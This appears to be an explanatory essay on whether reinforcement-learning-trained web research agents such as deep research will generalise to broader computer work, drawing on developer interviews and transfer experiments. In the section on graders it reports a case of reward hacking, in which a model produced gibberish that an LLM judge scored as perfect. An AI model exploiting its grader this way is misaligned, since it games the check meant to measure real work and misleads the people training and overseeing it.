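# Will agents trained for web research become general-purpose computer agents? The arguments, the evidence and the forecasts

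## The training recipe and what is being forecast

Deep research, which OpenAI released on 2 February 2025, is a ChatGPT feature that researches a user's request on the web. It spends five to thirty minutes searching and reading pages, then returns a report with citations. It is an agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step, an agent chooses an action, such as a search, a click or a command, and reads the result before choosing the next.

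The makers of ChatGPT's web research agent, which can write market reports, trained it by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever led to higher scores becomes more likely. They expected the same method to work for a wide range of other tasks that people do on computers. Whether it will depends a good deal on what the method requires.

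### How OpenAI built deep research

OpenAI built deep research from an early version of o3, then its most advanced reasoning model (a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate thought before it answers). It gave the model two tools. One was a browser without windows or buttons. In a talk that OpenAI (2025) posted on its forum, Edward Sun, a researcher on the project, called it an abstraction of a real browser with a fixed set of actions: issue a search query, click a link, scroll. The other tool ran Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model could do calculations and plot graphs. Deep research could not fill in a form or work a page with a mouse. Operator, a separate agent from January 2025, could do both, and OpenAI combined it with deep research that July.

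According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company created new browsing datasets for the training. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A second model, which also reasoned in a chain of thought, graded each response against the answer or the rubric. Sun gave one of the easier examples in his talk: find the title of a paper from a particular conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. Such a question takes a lot of searching to answer, but the response can be graded with almost no searching.

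OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) calls the training "end-to-end", which means that the score at the end of the whole task shapes every decision along the way. Many developers instead build agents by drawing up a graph of operations, putting a language model at some of the nodes, and fixing the order of the steps by hand. Josh Tobin, who led the product with Isa Fulford, had built agents of that sort at a startup. About three weeks after the launch, in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he said that a graph gets a team to a prototype quickly but then fails on real work, because nobody can foresee every situation the model will meet. He added that the model at each node has been trained only on things that resemble the decision it faces there.

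Fulford accepted that a script makes sense for a specific, predictable workflow, and Tobin wanted hard rules, such as never letting the model touch a particular database, to stay in human-written code. Their case for end-to-end training applies to tasks with too many branches to write down, and research on the open web is clearly one of them.

### One round of reinforcement learning

OpenAI has not published its algorithm, saying only that it used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a published method of the same general kind, shows the mechanics well enough. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used it for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

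One round goes like this. The model gets a task and attempts it several times over, independently, so that the attempts differ. For a research agent, an attempt is the whole sequence of thoughts, searches, clicks and code, down to the final answer. The grader gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the others in its group:

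advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. In the simplest version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt also becomes more probable. This effect cancels out only over many attempts, because pointless detours also occur in failed ones.

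Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, for rewards of 0 and 1, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have received about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

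If all eight attempts fail, the rewards and their mean are all 0, which makes every numerator in the formula 0, and the model does not change. The same happens if all eight succeed. Dropping the division would not help, because the zero comes from subtracting the mean. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a variant of the method, discards such groups and samples other tasks until the training batch contains only groups with mixed results. This takes extra computation, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, because the discarded attempts still have to be run. Filtering improves the batch, but the model still learns nothing from a task it never solves.

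How often does this happen? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability. If the model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, all of them get the same mark with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For groups of eight, that comes to:

| Model's success rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts teach nothing |
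|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would yield no signal because the problem was too easy or too hard. More attempts per task help. To get 95% of the learning signal that a very large group would provide, a task that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, and one that it solves one time in twenty needs 69. An agent's attempts may each run for many minutes, so larger groups can take a lot of computing time.

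The all-or-nothing example overstates the difficulty somewhat. With a rubric, an attempt that meets six of ten criteria scores higher than one that meets four, so the algorithm can learn from the difference even though neither attempt is good. Other RL algorithms compare an attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with its group, so eight failures can at least push the model away from what it did. But none of these methods can reinforce a success that never occurs. At a minimum, some attempts have to be better than others in a way the grader can detect.

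Some evidence also suggests that RL works largely by making existing successes more frequent. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL on two sets of mathematics problems. RL raised the accuracy of the majority answer among many samples, but not the share of problems for which at least one sample was right. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while the range of problems it could solve stayed about the same. This was one small model, and most of its RL questions had appeared in an earlier stage of training, so the result may not hold for much larger runs.

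Casey Chu of OpenAI's Operator team described the same precondition in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a later interview about the combined product. Chu said that before RL the model has to be able to complete tasks at a basic level, and that reaching that point with web pages had taken the team two or three years. (The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* attributes the remark to Fulford, but the published transcript, which is the better source, attributes it to Chu.) OpenAI had tried something similar in 2017 with World of Bits, which trained agents to use websites through low-level mouse and keyboard actions, but without starting from a large pretrained model. Its agents still performed far below humans. Asked what had changed since, Chu cited scale, and guessed at something like 100,000 times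 as much computation.

### Tobin's forecast

In the interview in early 2025, Tobin described the recipe as taking a state-of-the-art reasoning model, giving it the tools that people use in their jobs and daily lives, and optimising directly for the outcomes one wants from the agent. He expected this to scale to a wide range of uses, including some where the results would surprise people. He saw nothing to stop it from reaching more and more complex tasks, and concluded that AGI "is an operational problem now."

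AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Calling it an operational problem means claiming that the method exists and that the remaining work, though large, is building environments for agents to practise in, collecting good tasks, writing graders and paying for computers.

Tobin's forecast is bold but rather loose, with no date and no list of tasks. The closest he came to a number was a hope that deep research and its successors were "relatively close" to giving people back 1, 5, 10 or 25 percent of their time, depending on the work they do. He mentioned in passing that language models had become good enough to tune for any use, provided one can define a reward function for it. When ChatGPT agent came out, Sun similarly said that as long as one can judge whether the result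 is good, one can fairly reliably train the model to do better.

Given this and the arithmetic of the training round, the forecast holds only if someone can grade the work and the base model (the model before agent training) can already do it tolerably some of the time. The question about the conference paper is easy to grade. It is much less clear that a strategy memo for a particular client can be graded, since it may look fine to a grader and still be useless to the client. The base-model condition gets easier to meet as models get stronger, so tasks that gave no signal in 2025 may give plenty later with no change to the recipe. This is probably the best reason to take Tobin seriously.

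### Recipe reuse, skill transfer and joint-training gain

Tobin's forecast, read literally, is that the recipe will succeed again when developers apply it to new kinds of task, with new training data for each. This is *recipe reuse*. The forecast is easily mistaken for a stronger claim, *skill transfer*, which is that training a model on web research will also make it better at using spreadsheets or booking software that it never practised on. A third claim, *joint-training gain*, is that training on several kinds of task together makes a model better at each of them than training on that kind alone. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, but evidence for one is often used as evidence for another.

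To show recipe reuse, a developer collects tasks of a new kind, such as making slide decks, trains a model on them, and tests it on slide-making tasks it hasn't seen. The baseline should be the base model with the same tools, because access to a terminal and a slide library may improve results a good deal without any training. The claim would be weaker if, for some kind of work with plenty of tasks and a sensible grader, scores stayed flat after training, or rose without the people who use the output noticing a difference. Such cases are hard to observe from outside because companies announce the products that worked and don't publicize the training runs they abandoned, so the public record probably makes recipe reuse look more successful than it is.

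A test of skill transfer has to use tasks of a kind that the training left out. One can train a model on research alone, test it on form-filling or spreadsheets, and compare it with the same base model. No improvement, or a decline, counts against transfer. Deep research offers hints in both directions. Fulford recalled in OpenAI's forum talk that the company had been training mostly on mathematics, science and code, and that the team wanted to train directly on real-world tasks rather than rely solely on transfer from those subjects. After the launch, many people used deep research for programming, which neither Fulford nor Tobin had planned for. This is weak evidence of transfer, because o3 could already program and a browser gave it access to current documentation, so the browsing training itself may have contributed little or nothing.

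Sun argued for joint-training gain in the interview about ChatGPT agent. He cited "lots of positive transfers" between research, operating a computer and making slides as a reason to train a single agent for all three, but gave no figures. A proper test needs at least three models trained from the same base, one on research, one on computer use and one on both. If the mixed model beats each specialist at the specialist's own task, the claim holds for that pair. If it loses to them, the two kinds of task are interfering with each other. A tie is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the training budget. If the mixed model was trained on as many research tasks as the research specialist, plus the computer-use tasks, a tie means that the extra training did not improve its research. If both had the same total amount of training, the mixed model has matched the specialist with perhaps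 half the research practice, which favours mixing.

These differences affect how quickly a research agent could become a general one. If only recipe reuse holds, agents will spread through office work one kind of task at a time, as fast as developers can build datasets and graders, and they won't be able to do the many uncommon tasks that no one builds for. Strong skill transfer would let them do many of those tasks without new datasets or graders. Joint-training gain falls between the two, because each new dataset would also improve performance on the old tasks, but someone would still have to make it. Fulford described the plan for ChatGPT agent as finding ways to train it on tasks "as diverse" as possible. That is recipe reuse on a large scale, possibly with some hope of transfer.

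### Held-in and held-out gain

Measuring transfer takes two numbers, which Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) define in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained small open models in one environment at a time, then tested each model in that environment and four others. An environment is the setting an agent acts in, with its own tasks, actions and scoring. The *held-in gain* is the model's change in score from the base model in the environment it trained in. The *held-out gain* is the average change in the environments it did not train in. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses the same design with four environments, training in one and testing in the other three.

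One of the models that Xi and colleagues trained is a distant and much smaller relative of deep research. It has 7 billion parameters and practised only on SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine. Its scores, in percent:

| Environment | Base model | After training on SearchQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (question answering with search) | 31.19 | 46.12 | +14.93 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.59 | 47.07 | +18.48 |
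| TextCraft (crafting items in a text game) | 33.63 | 35.25 | +1.62 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 26.56 | 16.75 | −9.81 |
| BabyAI (moving about a grid world) | 67.00 | 80.33 | +13.33 |

The held-in gain is 14.93 points, and the held-out gain, the mean of the other four changes, is 5.91 points. Dividing the held-out gain by the held-in gain gives a rough measure of transfer. The ratio here is 0.40, so for every point the model gained where it trained, it gained an average of 0.4 points elsewhere. A ratio near 1 would mean that training helps about as much elsewhere as where the model trained, a ratio near 0 that it has little effect elsewhere, and a negative ratio that it lowers scores elsewhere.

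The ratio is best read alongside the two gains it comes from. The average here covers one environment where the model lost almost ten points and another where it gained more than it did in its training environment. A small held-in gain, the denominator, also inflates the ratio. The same 7-billion-parameter model, trained in ALFWorld instead, gained 65.44 points there and 3.13 elsewhere, a ratio of about 0.05. Its held-out gain was roughly half that of the search-trained model, but its ratio was one-eighth as large, mostly because its held-in gain was more than four times as large. A point on one test is also not worth the same as a point on another.

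Measuring either gain also requires a score for the right base model, which is usually missing for commercial products. At launch, OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across more than a hundred subjects, while o1 had scored 9.1%. The 17.5-point difference combines the effects of a stronger base model, two extra tools and the browsing training, because deep research ran on o3 and OpenAI's table marks it as the only system that used browsing and Python. It therefore doesn't measure the held-out gain from training alone, even though Fulford later described the exam as outside the distribution of the training tasks. Isolating that gain would require o3's score with the same browser and Python tool before the browsing training.

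## The arguments for and against wide generalisation

Both sides largely agree that RL improves models at the tasks they are trained on, but they disagree about what else it improves. Developers seldom publish the baselines needed to measure this transfer, so both sides rely heavily on analogy, arithmetic and how the companies involved behave.

### Shared sub-skills

The simplest argument for skill transfer is that computer work requires the same few abilities, whatever its subject. Someone writing a market report has to plan, look things up, check figures and abandon approaches that fail, and so does someone reconciling a month of invoices. If RL on whole tasks strengthens these abilities, and not just habits specific to web pages, then an agent trained on research should also get somewhat better at reconciling invoices, even with no training on that task.

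*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 2,000 papers on RL environments, similarly defines positive transfer as occurring when learning one task speeds up the learning of another through shared sub-skills or representations. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written for Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, suggests some candidates for these sub-skills by describing an agent that copies an existing program from its specification. The agent needs skills that aren't specific to programming: reading long instructions closely, following them exactly, noticing and repairing its earlier mistakes, keeping up its standard over a very long job, and not settling for work that only looks finished.

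If this is right, there should also be a joint-training gain, since practice on either task exercises the skills they share. After training on research, an agent should also abandon spreadsheet tasks less often and catch more of its own errors, but write lookup formulas about as badly as before.

One argument against wide generalisation is that the same word can cover several skills. Checking a claim in a report means comparing it with the source, while checking a spreadsheet means tracing formulas back through the cells. To recover from following a useless search result, an agent can go back a page, but it can't undo sending a customer the wrong invoice that way. Habits can also conflict, since reading one more source often helps in research but wastes time when an agent filling in a form already has everything it needs. Luo and colleagues call this interference, where competing objectives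 pull the model's parameters in different directions and performance drops.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, doubts that heavy practice in one domain improves general ability much. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a familiar failure of coding models. A user asks the model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first. Yet the same models do very well on hard programming tests. The ability to recover from errors seems not to have carried over even from one kind of programming to another, although it is the sort of ability that is supposed to carry over.

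Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He said current models are like the first student, only more so. The analogy is a good illustration of why a high score in one area may not predict performance in others, but it doesn't explain what the second student has, which Sutskever called "the 'it' factor", so it gives little idea of how much transfer to expect. His bug story, an anecdote from 2025, shows that shared sub-skills can fail to transfer but doesn't show how often this happens.

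### Breadth of training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that models generalise once their training is broad enough. In *Dario Amodei* (2026), he gave Patel the example of OpenAI's early language models, which he saw first-hand. GPT-1 learned from a fairly narrow collection of literary text, perhaps a billion words, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression.

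Amodei expects RL to follow the same course. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He says Anthropic wants its environments to be varied enough for the model to handle what it hasn't seen. It isn't trying to cover every skill, just as it doesn't collect web pages to cover every possible sentence. The earlier essay *Scaling Hypothesis* proposed a mechanism for this kind of generalisation in language models. It holds that a neural network trained on little data memorises or picks up superficial patterns, and that hard and varied enough problems force it to learn something more general.

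This argument gives weaker support than it may seem to for wide generalisation from web research alone. An agent trained only on web research would be like GPT-1. Amodei's analogy implies that its skills would transfer poorly, and that wide transfer would come only after the developer had added many other environments. Barnett and colleagues accept this. They describe present-day RL as fine-tuning on narrow tasks, with abilities that deteriorate quickly outside the training contexts, and they expect thousands of diverse environments to change that.

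Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice that would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. By comparison, writing the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training data would take a person tens of thousands of years. They put the computation in R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ operations. A run a thousand times larger would be comparable to the pre-training of a leading model, and it would need about a thousand times as much task time if developers reused each task as often as DeepSeek did. That comes to about 6,000 years, which they round to 10,000 because so much is uncertain. They estimate that about the same amount of human work went into Windows Server 2008 or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

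No one could write all those tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose having agents replicate existing software and grading each copy by whether it behaves identically to the original. This is an ingenious way to produce a large number of tasks, but it's less clear that it would produce a broad range, because they would all be software projects. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication would be enough to fully automate labour, and say that a sophisticated coder needn't be competent at high-level management or at planning outside software.

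Sutskever gave Patel a more basic reason to distrust the analogy. Developers didn't have to choose the data for pre-training language models, because they could use everything. For RL they have to choose which environments to build, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they hope to do well on. A large collection built that way could be much narrower than it looks. Realism matters as well as variety. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* warns that an agent trained in clean simulations with a single broken part to find learns to solve the simulations, whereas in a real company a dozen services depend on one another and each fails in its own way.

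RL may also make poorer use of variety than pre-training does. *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), a post on Eric Jang's blog, gives an early version of this objection, describing RL algorithms as much less computationally efficient than supervised learning at absorbing large amounts of diverse data. The objection has probably weakened since then, because developers now routinely apply RL to large language models, which have already absorbed a great deal of diverse data. But part of it still holds, because pre-training gives the model feedback on every word, while the simplest kind of RL gives it one score for a long attempt. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described this to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) as "sucking supervision through a straw".

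As evidence, Amodei told Patel that performance rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount, and that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of RL tasks, not only in mathematics. This supports recipe reuse, because it concerns tasks the model practises. Supporting the breadth argument would take evidence that scores on unpractised tasks rise as the number of training environments grows, and Amodei didn't describe such a result.

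### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

On the elicitation view, RL mostly makes a model succeed more often at tasks it can already sometimes do. An agent's generality would then come from its base model, and months of training on browsing would add little to it.

RL could seem to create an ability that the model already had. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on some task from 2% to 40%. To a user who asks once, a model that almost never managed the task now often does. But if the original model has 200 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The DeepSeekMath model fitted this pattern.

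Several people who build agents give the base model much of the credit. Karpathy told Patel that an early OpenAI agent he worked on, which operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, came far too early because it had no language model underneath. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Tobin used the AI researcher Yann LeCun's analogy, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, supervised learning the frosting, and RL the cherries on top. Tobin said that around 2015 the field was trying to add the cherries before it had a cake. Fulford said in the same interview that much of deep research's skill at analysis came from the training of o3, its underlying model.

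Fulford's remark shows that the browsing training built on existing abilities, but some of those abilities may have come from o3's earlier RL on mathematics, science and code rather than from pre-training.

The elicitation view mostly favours recipe reuse, since RL can work on more tasks as base models improve. But it seems discouraging for skill transfer, since if an agent trained for research turned out to be good at spreadsheets, that skill would have come from its base model and not from its research training.

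But elicitation can be broad too. Karpathy recalled being surprised by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. A little fine-tuning on conversational text turned a model that merely continued documents into an assistant, which kept all its knowledge from pre-training and didn't need separate training for each subject. If agent training similarly teaches the model mainly to keep going, use its tools and look at the results, then practice at research could bring out abilities in many other fields. This is only a possibility, because the fine-tuning in that example was imitation and not RL, but it means that "RL only elicits" isn't by itself a reason to expect narrow agents.

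Even if RL adds only reliability, reliability is most of what matters on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one time in 200. If training raises that to 99%, it will finish about 60% of the time. The model can't do any single step that it couldn't do before, but it can now do a task that it almost never finished. Once it sometimes finishes such tasks, RL has successes to reinforce, and the next round of training can start from a higher level. Karpathy, who is otherwise scathing about RL, grants that it can find solutions a person might never have come up with.

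So the two sides may partly be using different definitions of a new ability. To test the stronger claim, one would give the base model the same tools and a very large number of attempts, and see whether it ever solves what the trained agent solves. This is expensive, because a model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. The test can also overstate the base model's ability, because thousands of attempts at a question with a short numerical answer will produce some lucky guesses. A fair test would have to check how the model reached the answer.

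### What a grader can score

A lot of valuable work doesn't come with a score. If the training recipe works only on tasks that a program or another model can grade, agents will become very good at some parts of office work and improve slowly at the rest. This is an objection to reusing the recipe, whereas most of the other objections concern transfer.

Amodei takes it fairly seriously. He told Patel that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods, is about tasks that are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

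The obvious workaround is to have another language model do the grading, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's flaws. Karpathy gave Patel the example of a training run in which one model solved mathematics problems and a second judged the solutions. The reward suddenly jumped to perfect because the first model was producing solutions that began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses of the same kind, and RL is very good at finding them. Karpathy estimates that developers can train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

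The tasks that can be graded for training include more than mathematics and code. OpenAI trained deep research partly on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics, and many people found the product useful. It is hard to say how much more can be graded, because OpenAI hasn't published how much of the improvement came from these tasks and how much from questions with known answers. Rubrics also work best for things that someone can list in advance, such as whether a report covers the main competitors, and it is harder to write one that checks whether the report tells the client what matters.

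Amodei himself replied that models already show "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. Patel was suspicious of the emphasis on verification, since people get good at many things that no one scores for them. Amodei answered that, at worst, many skills will carry over from verifiable tasks but won't cover everything that unverifiable tasks require. If he is right, the grading problem matters much less. But he gave no figures, and he answered an objection about reusing the training recipe by betting that skills will transfer, which won't reassure anyone who doubts transfer for other reasons.

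In a comment on Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a slower solution, in which more tasks become gradable as models improve. He thinks people learn on the job largely by noticing for themselves whether something went well. Models do this less robustly, and their judgement becomes unreliable when training optimises against it, but Greenblatt regards this as a difference of degree that is shrinking.

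If the grading argument is right, agents should acquire easily graded skills before others. Much computer use is easier to grade than a research report, because a program can check whether a file has the right contents, a meeting is in the calendar or an order went through. Operating software should therefore be one of the easier skills to add to a research agent, and writing a persuasive strategy memo one of the harder ones.

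### Why laboratories build environments skill by skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) bases his main argument on the supply chain of firms that build RL environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He notes that models are trained on these programs in advance, whereas people don't rehearse every program they might ever need. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He infers that the laboratories expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

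SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* documents this supply chain. It names nine of the firms, including Mechanize, and lists products they imitate, including Slack, Salesforce, Gmail, Microsoft OneDrive and Discord. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that benchmark gains reflect billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and worked answers that target the very abilities being tested.

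Patel thinks this can't go on indefinitely, and he tells a story to explain why. A biologist told him that part of her job is looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner called this a textbook problem and said one could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that one could, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's job contains many other small judgements, which change from day to day. A training run for each would cost more than it saved. So recipe reuse could work for every task anyone tried it on and still leave most jobs out of reach, because no one would try it on the thousands of small tasks those jobs involve.

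The companies' behaviour is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, though. Suppose that a given amount of practice on one program raises a model's score by 10 points on that program and by 5 points on programs it hasn't practised. That would be strong transfer, with a ratio of 0.5, but a company whose customers spend their days in Excel would still build an Excel environment, because direct practice would raise the model's Excel score by twice as much. The existence of these environments therefore shows that transfer is incomplete, but not whether the ratio is 0.05 or 0.5.

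Patel anticipates a version of this argument, that building in a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it anew for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he answers that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company or a situation, which no laboratory can build in beforehand, and that models have no good way to pick it up later. That is a reasonable point, but it concerns learning on the job rather than generalisation. An agent could transfer its skills well to unfamiliar software and still be unable to remember what its manager told it two months earlier.

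He also argues against the view that the environments are a stopgap until AI can do AI research. Automating an AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, he says, so the companies must expect to need that skill for its own sake. Perhaps they do, but they also have products to sell in the meantime. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* gives a simpler explanation, that RL on more data works and learning on the fly so far doesn't.

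Amodei's explanation, that companies want variety rather than coverage, would fit the same purchases. The two accounts differ on which environments a company would buy. A company seeking variety should prefer a new kind of task to another imitation of an office application. SemiAnalysis's list of popular workplace products looks more like coverage, although SemiAnalysis also describes combining such platforms into more varied tasks. Vendors advertise generalisation. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) claim that training in their simulated customer-support company also improves agents outside it. They work for Surge AI, which makes the simulation.

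### Reading pages and operating screens

The last argument applies directly to deep research, which learned mostly from text. Operating software means finding things on a screen, moving a pointer to them and noticing what changed, and reading text gives no practice at any of this. A model trained mostly on text might know a lot about the web and still struggle with a date picker.

In June 2025 Patel gave several reasons to expect slow progress in computer use, even with direct training. No one has a stock of recorded computer use for pre-training as large as the one that existed for text. He quotes an essay by Mechanize that compares this to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which wouldn't have been nearly enough even with today's computers. The basic actions are unfamiliar to a language model. Images take more computing power to process than words, and an agent may have to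 work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

An example illustrates the last point. Eight attempts at a two-hour task take 16 hours of agent time. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, about two-thirds of such groups contain no success and the model learns nothing from them, so getting a useful group takes about 47 hours on average. Eight attempts at a ten-minute research question that the model gets right half the time take 80 minutes, and nearly every group is useful. On these figures, a useful group takes 35 times as much agent time for the two-hour task. This slows the recipe down but doesn't stop it, and the time needed falls quickly as the success rate rises.

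Patel concedes that training on text may already have given models a decent idea of how interfaces work, and that RL may need less data than he supposes. He also suggests that models that write good front-end code might generate their own practice interfaces, though he is sceptical of that. Amodei later recalled to Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop software, had risen from perhaps 15% when Anthropic first released computer use to 65–70% about fifteen months later. He still thought that computer use had to become more reliable, and that this was one of the things holding back deployment. The rise counts against the most pessimistic version of the interface argument. But companies train models directly for computer use, so the rise shows that the same training recipe can be reused, and leaves open whether learning to read web pages helps a model operate an interface.

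Shared sub-skills, such as planning, and interface skills may multiply, so that improving one helps more when the other is strong. Suppose an agent completes an office task only if it both plans properly and operates the program properly, and that the two are independent. Research training raises the chance of a proper plan from 60% to 90%. If the agent can operate the program only 30% of the time, its success rate rises from 18% to 27%, a gain of 9 points. If it can operate the program 90% of the time, the rate rises from 54% to 81%, a gain of 27 points, three times as large. An early test on a model that was clumsy with software could therefore find little transfer, while a later test on a model that used software well could find plenty, and both results would be correct for the model tested.

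### Predictions that experiments could test

Both sides expect a model to get better at whatever its developer trains it to do next. When a company announces an agent that makes better slides, Amodei and Patel can each take it as confirmation, so such announcements won't settle much between them. Their expectations differ about cases like these:

| Experiment | If skills generalise widely | If skills stay narrow |
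|---|---|---|
| Train on 1, 10 and 100 environments, with the same total number of attempts, then test on unfamiliar software | Held-out gain keeps rising with the number of environments | Held-out gain levels off early, or appears only in software much like that used in training |
| Train on web research alone, then test the same office tasks through text commands and through the screen | Scores rise in both versions | Scores rise only in the text version, or in neither |
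| Train only on tasks with checkable answers, then have professionals compare memos from before and after, without knowing which is which | They prefer the later memos | They have no preference, even though scores on checkable tasks went up |
| Add new applications one at a time to a broadly trained model | Each takes less practice than the one before | Each takes about as much practice as the one before |

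The first of these bears most directly on the dispute, but is easy to do badly. A hundred environments will usually include harder problems than one, so a rise in held-out gain might come from difficulty rather than variety. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner's *Proposal* singles out the complexity of problems as a major difference between RL and language modelling, and suggests measuring how generalisation changes with it, much as researchers have measured how language models improve with size. A good test would vary the number of environments at a fixed difficulty, and then vary the difficulty with the number fixed.

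Each test also needs software that the model has never practised on. Outsiders can't be sure of that with a commercial model, because companies rarely disclose which applications they trained it to use. Researchers can control all of the agent training for a small open model, but a result from a model with 7 billion parameters may not hold for one many times that size.

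## Controlled experiments that train in one environment and test in others

Xi and colleagues compared ten agents, including the 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on SearchQA. For each of the five environments, they trained one copy of Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version.

The five environments run entirely in text but accept different commands. An agent can only search and click in WebShop, the online shop, but has thirteen commands for the household chores in ALFWorld, such as opening, heating and slicing. Only BabyAI, the grid world, lists the available actions at every step. Training used GRPO with eight attempts per task, and each test score is an average over eight attempts.

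### Large gains where the agent trained, small gains elsewhere

For the 7-billion-parameter model, scores changed by this many points from the base model (held-in gains in bold):

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out gain | Held-out ÷ held-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.91** | +2.09 | +7.12 | −2.43 | +12.21 | +4.75 | 0.08 |
| SearchQA | +18.48 | **+14.93** | +1.62 | −9.81 | +13.33 | +5.91 | 0.40 |
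| TextCraft | +9.71 | +1.00 | **+47.25** | +4.94 | +10.95 | +6.65 | 0.14 |
| ALFWorld | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | **+65.44** | +5.91 | +3.13 | 0.05 |
| BabyAI | −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | **+21.79** | −3.23 | −0.15 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 points in the others, about a twelfth as much. The smaller model's average held-out gain was nearly the same, at 3.32 points. Of the 20 held-out scores, 15 rose, but several of the changes are too small to mean much. TextCraft has only 100 test tasks, so a change of 1.62 points there amounts to fewer than two tasks. The table also gives only one score for each pair of training and test environments, with no range over repeated training runs.

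Skills carried over far better within an environment than between environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. An agent can apparently go well beyond its training tasks as long as the shop and the commands stay the same. This is a reason to expect research agents to improve on harder research questions, but it is little evidence of how well they would handle spreadsheets.

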